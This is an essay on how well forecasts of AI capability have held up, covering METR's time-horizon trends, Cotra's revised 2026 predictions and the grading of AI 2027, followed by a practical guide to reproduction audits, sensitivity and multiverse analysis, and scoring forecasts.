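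The main reason is cost. If a large training run cost $1 million in 2018 and the price of computing power halved every two years, doubling compute every 3.4 months would bring the cost of the largest run to about $36 billion by 2023. Doubling it every 5.7 months would bring the cost to about $260 million. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, so developers could at first expand very quickly by buying more chips. But nobody can multiply a budget by eight every year for long. Carey warned in July 2018 that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. He could conclude this from the price of computing power, without a better curve.

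### METR's trend after a year

METR's original trend was wrong in the other direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. The next table projects that figure forward using METR's doubling time of 207 days and compares the projections with later measurements.

| Model | Days later | Trend | Original task suite | New task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
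| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 2.5 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 3.2 hours | – | 12 hours |

Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, nearly four times the projected 3.2 hours, about 13 months early. This comparison is approximate because METR changed the task suite in January 2026 and corrected its fitting code in March. But the projected trend was also too slow on the original suite, so the new tasks don't explain the whole error. Even the lowest of Barry's corrected estimates for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is well above the projection.

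The faster trend in METR's original paper, a 143-day doubling time for 2024 models, came closer. It projects 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6, which is still less than half the measured value but close to Barry's lowest estimate. However, an analyst in early 2025 would have had only a handful of models to justify choosing that trend.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Forecasters who knew that the trend might have sped up still underestimated it. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and she had added a few hours in case the recent, faster rate continued.

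Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the results on long tasks, where Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once.

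She also gave a reason why horizons might grow even faster. People can split a month-long project into smaller pieces much more easily than a one-hour task. If AI systems can do the same, a system that reliably handles two-week tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length.

Cotra may have overcorrected. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report on the November update from Kinniment and colleagues. According to that report, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. If that means around 40 hours, it is above Cotra's January median and at the top of her January range, but far below 100 hours. The figure is second-hand and comes from a different version of the task suite, and the year isn't over, so it isn't enough to judge which of her two forecasts was better.

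Cotra had also made ten predictions about specific tasks, giving five an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five a 20% chance. She graded them that August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Field | 80% prediction | 20% prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon at a ten-year-old's level: met | *Slay the Spire 2* at a top player's level: not met |
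| Organising | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding with 100 guests: not met |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-quality short film: not met |
| Designing games | Simple visual novel: probably met | Ten-hour text adventure: not met |
| Mathematics | Hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: met | Paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra's overall impression is that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, but the table supports that only weakly. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of December, and by mid-August there were two clear successes, one probable and two doubtful. That is a little ahead of schedule, but with ten predictions it could easily be chance. She also says she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

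The Forecasting Research Institute has seen similar revisions in its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panelists raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. This suggests that recent progress surprised them. It does not yet show that their earlier forecasts were wrong, because neither version can be checked until 2040.

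### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gave dates for many measurable quantities, so it is unusually easy to check. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* concluded that these quantities were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, for instance, the leading AI company's valuation rose from $300 billion at publication in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October. If the rise took six months instead of two, the pace was a third of what was predicted. Revenue exceeded the prediction, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

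The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged within each category before combining the categories. They reasoned, sensibly, that computing power is a weaker indicator of capability than the other categories. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, up to 19 points higher.

The grade for the 80% time horizon depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the April 2025 timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the erroneous curve shown on the website. Under a strict rule, the grade should use the 0.66 figure, because readers saw the website curve.

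Reviewers can grade a forecast differently even when it concerns a public benchmark. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. AI Futures Project credits the best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, with 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* credits the same model with 80%, about three fifths of the gain, and calls Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% in late September remarkably close. The higher scores probably come from letting the model make several attempts in parallel. Sonnet 4.5's score also came a month or more after the deadline, a substantial delay for a forecast made only four months ahead.

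A larger group of forecasters made a similar mix of errors in a 2025 survey by AI Digest, reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the result was 81%, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as the working figure. The increase from 65% to 75% doesn't show that progress sped up, because the forecasters had also removed some old predictions, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores.

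The forecasters were most wrong about how much attention the public would pay to AI, because the survey they had chosen to track this showed no progress. Their grade for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's AI research, was also far below most of the others. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland explained that it was low mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start. A lower starting point puts actual uplift behind the forecast even if it grows as fast as predicted.

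### From 75% to five months ahead

Three months later, uplift led to the opposite conclusion. On 5 November, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in previous years, although its researchers wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*.

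The November result concerns only one quantity, so it doesn't replace the August grade, which averaged many. It is also much less certain than it sounds. If the true speed-up were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, the AI-driven figure would be only 1.24. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check METR's estimate.

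If METR is right, the project's own model missed badly. Less than three months earlier, the model had given a speed-up this large by November a less than 4% chance, even with the settings of the project's most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo. According to a post quoted in Zvi (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that would let a company dispense with its human researchers, moved from about 2030 to 2027. The project's timelines had lengthened during 2025, so its forecasters have now made large revisions in both directions.

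In August they had been slightly more confident than before. They had estimated the date of full coding automation separately from time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift, and the three estimates were close together. Kokotajlo treated this as independent confirmation, but the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

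There are too few independent cases to estimate how often AI trend forecasts fail, or whether they usually predict progress that is too fast or too slow. METR's trend, Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon and the horizon curve in *AI 2027* all depend on METR's chart, so the fast growth since 2024 shouldn't be counted as three separate surprises. OpenAI's compute trend is more independent, but it is only one case.

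### Short-range success and long-range forecasts

Naam argues that *AI 2027* was far too fast even on time horizons. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work inside the companies is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, less than a hundredth of what the scenario's curve implies. This comparison is unfair to the forecast, because the curve referred to METR's tasks, and experts may do such tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. But even if the gap is divided by ten to allow for that, it is still more than tenfold. A forecast could therefore be right about METR's measure and still greatly overstate what AI can do at work.

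The grade of 1.04 for time horizons is also little evidence about the later part of the curve. The constant and superexponential versions of the April 2025 forecast illustrate this, using the same central values as before (15 minutes and 4.5 months).

| Date | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 70 minutes | 78 minutes |
| December 2027 | 40 hours | 1,500 hours |

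The two differ by 11% in January 2026, far less than the error in a single measurement, but by a factor of 37 at the end of 2027.

The trajectory behind the 1.04 figure is steeper still and reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) at the end of 2026. Naam puts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, at four hours. Reaching 120 hours by the end of December would require the horizon to double every 55 days, while the fastest of METR's published trends doubles every 89 days.

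## How to run a reproduction audit and a sensitivity analysis

Outsiders found many of the mistakes described so far, usually by rerunning someone else's analysis. A reproduction audit does this systematically, to check whether a published result follows from its data and method. A sensitivity analysis then measures how much the result changes when the analyst makes different but reasonable choices. The audit has to come first, because an analyst who can't reproduce the original number can't tell whether a new result comes from the changed choice or from a mistake in the rerun.

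### The audit in seven stages

1. Fix the claim. Write down the exact number, its unit, its interval and its conditions. Kwa and colleagues have a doubling time of 207 days in their main analysis and 218 days in an appendix example, and they count 170 tasks in one place and 169 in another. Careful reading catches such contradictions but doesn't show which number is right.
2. Obtain the data and code as they stood at publication. METR's public files for METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cover both the old and the new task suite. But METR's correction of March 2026 changed the estimates without changing the suite's name, so an auditor should also record the date and the version of the code. Comparing saved copies reveals later revisions, but not errors that were there from the start.
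3. Rerun the code unchanged. This exposes missing files, undocumented settings and published numbers that the code doesn't produce. It can't expose a mistake in the code.
4. If the data aren't public, recover them from the figures, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for Chinchilla. Before using the recovered points, check that they reproduce a number from the original paper. Recovered data can reveal a bad fit, but they can't include points that the chart leaves out.
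5. Reimplement the method from its written description, without looking at the code. This reveals differences between what the researchers described and what they programmed, such as the wrong average in the *AI 2027* timelines model. It doesn't test assumptions that both versions share.
6. Compare the numbers, intervals and plots, with a tolerance chosen beforehand. Each can be wrong when the others look right. DeepMind's exponent for Chinchilla was plausible, but its interval was about 50 times too narrow. A mismatch at this stage shows that something differs, but not what.
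7. Trace each difference to its cause. Start from one version and change one thing at a time until it matches the other, as Porian and colleagues did with the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws. This explains the disagreement, though someone still has to judge which choice is better.

### A forecast of 2039, corrected to 2030

In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025), a pseudonymous writer who contributed one task to METR's HCAST collection, applied several of these stages to METR's chart. After rebuilding the method and reproducing the headline results, abstractapplic changed the data. Leaving out tasks whose human completion times METR had estimated rather than measured made almost no difference. Keeping only the HCAST tasks that METR classed as fully private, which models are least likely to have seen in training, moved the projected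 date for AI that can do month-long tasks to mid-2039, ten years later than METR's estimate.

Megan Kinniment, one of the METR paper's authors, suspected that the filter had removed too much. It had dropped the SWAA tasks, which include every task under a minute, although METR had never published those either. Without them, the models from before 2023 fail every remaining task and have no measurable horizon, so the trend covers about two years instead of six. When the contributor left those models in and ignored the program's warnings, the forecast date was mid-2024. With the SWAA tasks restored, the forecast returned to mid-2030.

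The contributor had also used a calendar month instead of METR's working month, which adds about 14 months at METR's long-run pace. The contributor thought this made little difference, but it is more than twice the half-year that the privacy filter added in the end.

Rerunning an analysis can't reveal some errors. METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of one contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version. METR also paid both the contributor and the task's tester more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for both of them, but someone with only the data file wouldn't know about the incentive.

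### How METR tested the one-month date

In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis of the one-month date, which is when the trend reaches 167 hours. Each row of their chart covers one source of error. For each row, they altered the data at random 10,000 times, refitting the trend and recording the new date each time.

In three of the rows, they resampled the tasks, runs and models. In another, they multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on how much real human times vary. They also varied two of their own choices, task weighting and regularisation, in ten combinations. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. When they used only the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027.

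The interval is narrow mainly because the slope hardly varies. An appendix illustrates this with OpenAI's o1, whose 39-minute horizon is eight doublings short of a month, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would add 4.8. A sensitivity analysis should therefore concentrate on whatever could change the slope. The row for human times doesn't do this well, because it gives every task an independent error rather than one that grows with task length.

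In a reply under the post, Kwa ran the same analysis on the contributor's narrower data, using only the fully private HCAST tasks and the 2024–2025 trend. The 80% interval spanned early 2026 to mid-2047. At first the program would not run, because the horizon fell over time in some resamples.

He attributed the width to two factors that together multiply the uncertainty by 6.9. Using 32 tasks instead of 170 widens the error bars by √(170/32), or 2.3 times, and covering a third of the time span makes the slope three times less certain. He fairly described the result as consistent with the paper's but uninformative. The result also means that METR's two-year interval depends on the very short tasks and on the many HCAST tasks that are at least partly public.

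### From single changes to all combinations

Changing one analysis choice at a time is easy to follow, but it misses choices that matter only in combination. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running every reasonable combination instead, and called the resulting set of datasets and results a multiverse.

Steegen and colleagues reanalyzed a psychology paper in which single women reported less religiosity when they were fertile, while women in relationships reported more. The paper's two studies reported p-values of 0.012 and 0.004. Steegen and colleagues listed five choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and which participants to exclude. For the first study, the options gave 180 combinations. They removed 60 that were self-contradictory and ran the analysis on the other 120.

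Only seven of the 120 combinations gave a significant result (p below 0.05). In the second study, 88 of 210 did, and the outcome depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner", an answer that could mean either single or in a relationship. The best remedy is a clearer question, which would have cut the 120 combinations to 40. Similarly, timing more people on the long tasks would improve METR's chart more than another reanalysis would.

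In *Specification Curve* (2015; final version 2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a similar method. They include a specification, meaning one complete set of analytic choices, only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and isn't redundant. Running one specification with the logarithm of x + 1 and another with the logarithm of x + 1.1, for instance, would count the same choice twice.

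"Specification Curve Analysis" applies the method to a paper which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The 1,728 reasonable specifications gave estimates from one fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only about 37 supported the hurricane paper's finding. To draw the curve, the analyst sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks below each one which choices produced it. If all the high estimates share a choice, the reader can see it because the marks line up.

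The method ends with a joint test. For the hurricanes, this means shuffling the names among the storms many times, rerunning all 1,728 specifications each time, and checking whether the curve from the real data stands out from the shuffled ones. This test has little use for a trend forecast, because shuffling the release dates of AI models would only test whether horizons have risen at all, which is not in doubt.

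Preregistration, or committing to an analysis before seeing the data, prevents the analyst from choosing an analysis for its result. But Steegen and colleagues point out that it doesn't make the choice less arbitrary, because readers still see only one combination of choices. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest preregistering the whole specification curve. Fields beyond psychology and AI need this too. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, Short and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can often defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

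### A grid of 12 forecasts

The six METR models from the earlier hand calculation are enough for a small multiverse. The claim to test is the date when the 50% horizon reaches 167 hours. There are two options for each of four choices:

- The window begins with GPT-4 in 2023 or with the 2025 models.
- The fit includes all the models in the window or only OpenAI's main numbered releases, GPT-4 and GPT-5.
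- The horizons come from METR's original task suite or the new one.
- The doubling time stays constant, or each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

That makes 16 combinations. Four of them are impossible, because GPT-5 is the only numbered release in the 2025 window and one point doesn't make a trend. Each of the other 12 projections starts from the horizon of the newest model in its fit. (All the horizons predate METR's March 2026 correction.)

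| Models in the fit | Task suite | Doubling time | Date, constant | Date, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Original | 182 days | June 2028 | December 2027 |
| All six | New | 153 days | December 2027 | August 2027 |
| Five from 2025 | Original | 122 days | August 2027 | April 2027 |
| Five from 2025 | New | 118 days | July 2027 | March 2027 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Original | 188 days | October 2028 | January 2028 |
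| GPT-4 and GPT-5 | New | 148 days | November 2027 | May 2027 |

A report of the spread should begin with the range, March 2027 to October 2028, and then give the effect of each choice with the others held fixed. These figures come from the unrounded dates.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Five 2025 models instead of all six | 5 to 10 months earlier |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 instead of all six | From 3 months earlier to 4 months later |
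| Original suite instead of the new one | 1 to 11 months later |
| Shrinking doubling time instead of constant | 3 to 9 months earlier |

An analyst who started from all six models, the new suite and a constant doubling time, and changed one thing at a time, would have found dates from July 2027 to June 2028, a range of 11 months instead of 19. The analyst would also have concluded that using only GPT-4 and GPT-5 makes the date slightly earlier, but on the original suite, with a constant doubling time, that change makes it four months later.

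### Why the results don't get equal votes

Seven of the 12 dates fall by the first week of November 2027. That share depends on which options the analyst listed, so it isn't a 58% probability of one-month AI by then. The S-curve in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits about as well as its rivals and almost never reaches a month, so adding it as a third curve would turn a third of the results into "never". Adding a few more accelerating curves would make the share of "never" results small again, but neither change adds evidence.

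The listed options aren't equally good. The fits to GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone deserve little weight because a line through two points leaves no scatter to judge it by. Steegen and colleagues accept this, but they would still include every plausible option and let readers argue over the results. They add that if one option is clearly right, variation across that choice is uninformative.

This arguably applies to the task suites, since METR built the new one partly to fix faults in the old. Dropping the original suite would narrow the range to March through December 2027. But there is good reason to keep both, because they also differ in their mix of tasks, and neither mix is the correct one. One of the METR chart's main authors wrote in a METR note that the suite doesn't come from a well-defined population of tasks, so different reasonable ways of extending it could give quite different trends.

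It is better to weight curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit, the measure Epoch AI used to compare different curves. The analyst should choose the weights before seeing the forecast dates.

Each cell in the grid has its own statistical error, so a narrow grid wouldn't show that a forecast is precise. For the five 2025 models on the new suite, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 76 to 257 days. If the doubling time stays constant, that interval alone gives dates from December 2026 to May 2029, a wider range than the whole grid covers.

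### Correcting for the search

Readers usually see one analysis and don't know how many others the forecaster tried. This problem is familiar in finance. If a trader tests 200 independent strategies that are all worthless, the best will look, on average, about 2.7 standard errors better than zero through luck alone. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this by comparing a strategy's return, relative to its volatility, with the best result that luck would produce in the same number of attempts.

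In the self-published book *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026), who builds automated trading systems, adapts such methods to forecasts of artificial general intelligence. Like Chatfield, he objects that the usual intervals don't account for the search behind the chosen curve. His "Deflated Capability Forecast" widens the interval to allow for that search.

Saks preregistered a prediction that the method would make the interval of a well-known forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner at least 2.3 times as wide. The actual factor was 1.285. To his credit, Saks reports the failure prominently, but he blames his own expectation instead of the method, so the test could hardly have counted against the method. Nobody knows how wide the interval should have been, so a factor of 1.285 is no better established than one of 2.3.

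Saks acknowledges that several of the assumptions transfer poorly:

- The financial correction assumes a series of returns that are independent and whose behaviour doesn't change over time. AI progress is neither, since each model builds on the last and the pace may have changed in 2024.
- The correction needs the number of analyses tried. Forecasters rarely disclose it, and often nobody could reconstruct it.
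- A trading strategy has a natural measure of performance in its returns. A capability forecast has none until someone constructs it.

The number of attempts is also easy to misjudge from outside. The correction should depend on how many versions the forecaster looked at before choosing, not on how many were possible. Saks points out that Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff has about 70 parameters, which allow thousands of two-way changes and tens of thousands of three-way ones, but these are counts of possible versions. Even an accurate count of the versions examined would overstate the search if they overlap. The 12 results in the grid all reuse the same six models, so they are far from 12 independent attempts.

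Another of his proposals, walk-forward validation, transfers much better. It is essentially the hindcasting that Farmer and Lafond used, applied to a published forecast. It doesn't require guessing how many attempts were made, because a curve that fit best by luck will tend to do badly on new data. Saks notes that METR's remeasurement with a third more tasks isn't such a test, since it checked the measurements and not the projection years ahead.

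### What a forecast should publish

Li and colleagues propose a checklist for scaling laws that covers the formula, the training of the models, the collection of the data and the fitting. Most of it carries over to trends over time. A forecast that others can check needs the following:

- The data, frozen on the day of the forecast, with the version of every benchmark and the details of individual tasks. *How to game the METR plot* could point out how few tasks lay between one and four hours only because METR had published the length of each one.
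- The code, with software versions and random seeds. For the fit, this includes the error measure, the search algorithm, its starting values and the rule for stopping.
- Every model, task or run that the forecaster left out, with the reason.
- The reference points, such as the zero and unit of an index, the origin of the time axis, the way of counting parameters and the number of hours in a month.
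- The range of the data and the distance to the target. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law can reach beyond its data, so readers need to see the ratio.
- The alternatives tried, including those the forecaster abandoned, and their results.
- A dated prediction with probabilities and a scoring rule.

The sensitivity analysis also needs repeating with each update. METR warned in March 2026 that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of its task suite.

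A scoring rule should reward a forecaster for being right, but not for giving intervals so wide that they can't be wrong. One such rule is the interval score, where lower is better. For an 80% interval, the score is the width in years plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. Two of the intervals for one-month AI illustrate this, one from METR's paper (mid-2028 to mid-2030) and one from Kwa's rerun on private tasks (early 2026 to mid-2047).

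| One-month AI arrives | Score, METR's paper | Score, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2029 | 2 | about 21 |
| Start of 2027 | 17 | about 21 |

The narrow interval scores better even if it misses by 18 months. It loses only if it misses by more than about 1.9 years.

The forecaster also has to decide in advance who will measure the outcome, on which tasks, and what happens if the measurement stops or changes. For example, METR's March 2025 forecast concerned a 167-hour horizon, but the longest task in the suite took people about 30 hours, so no result on that suite could have shown that AI had reached that horizon.
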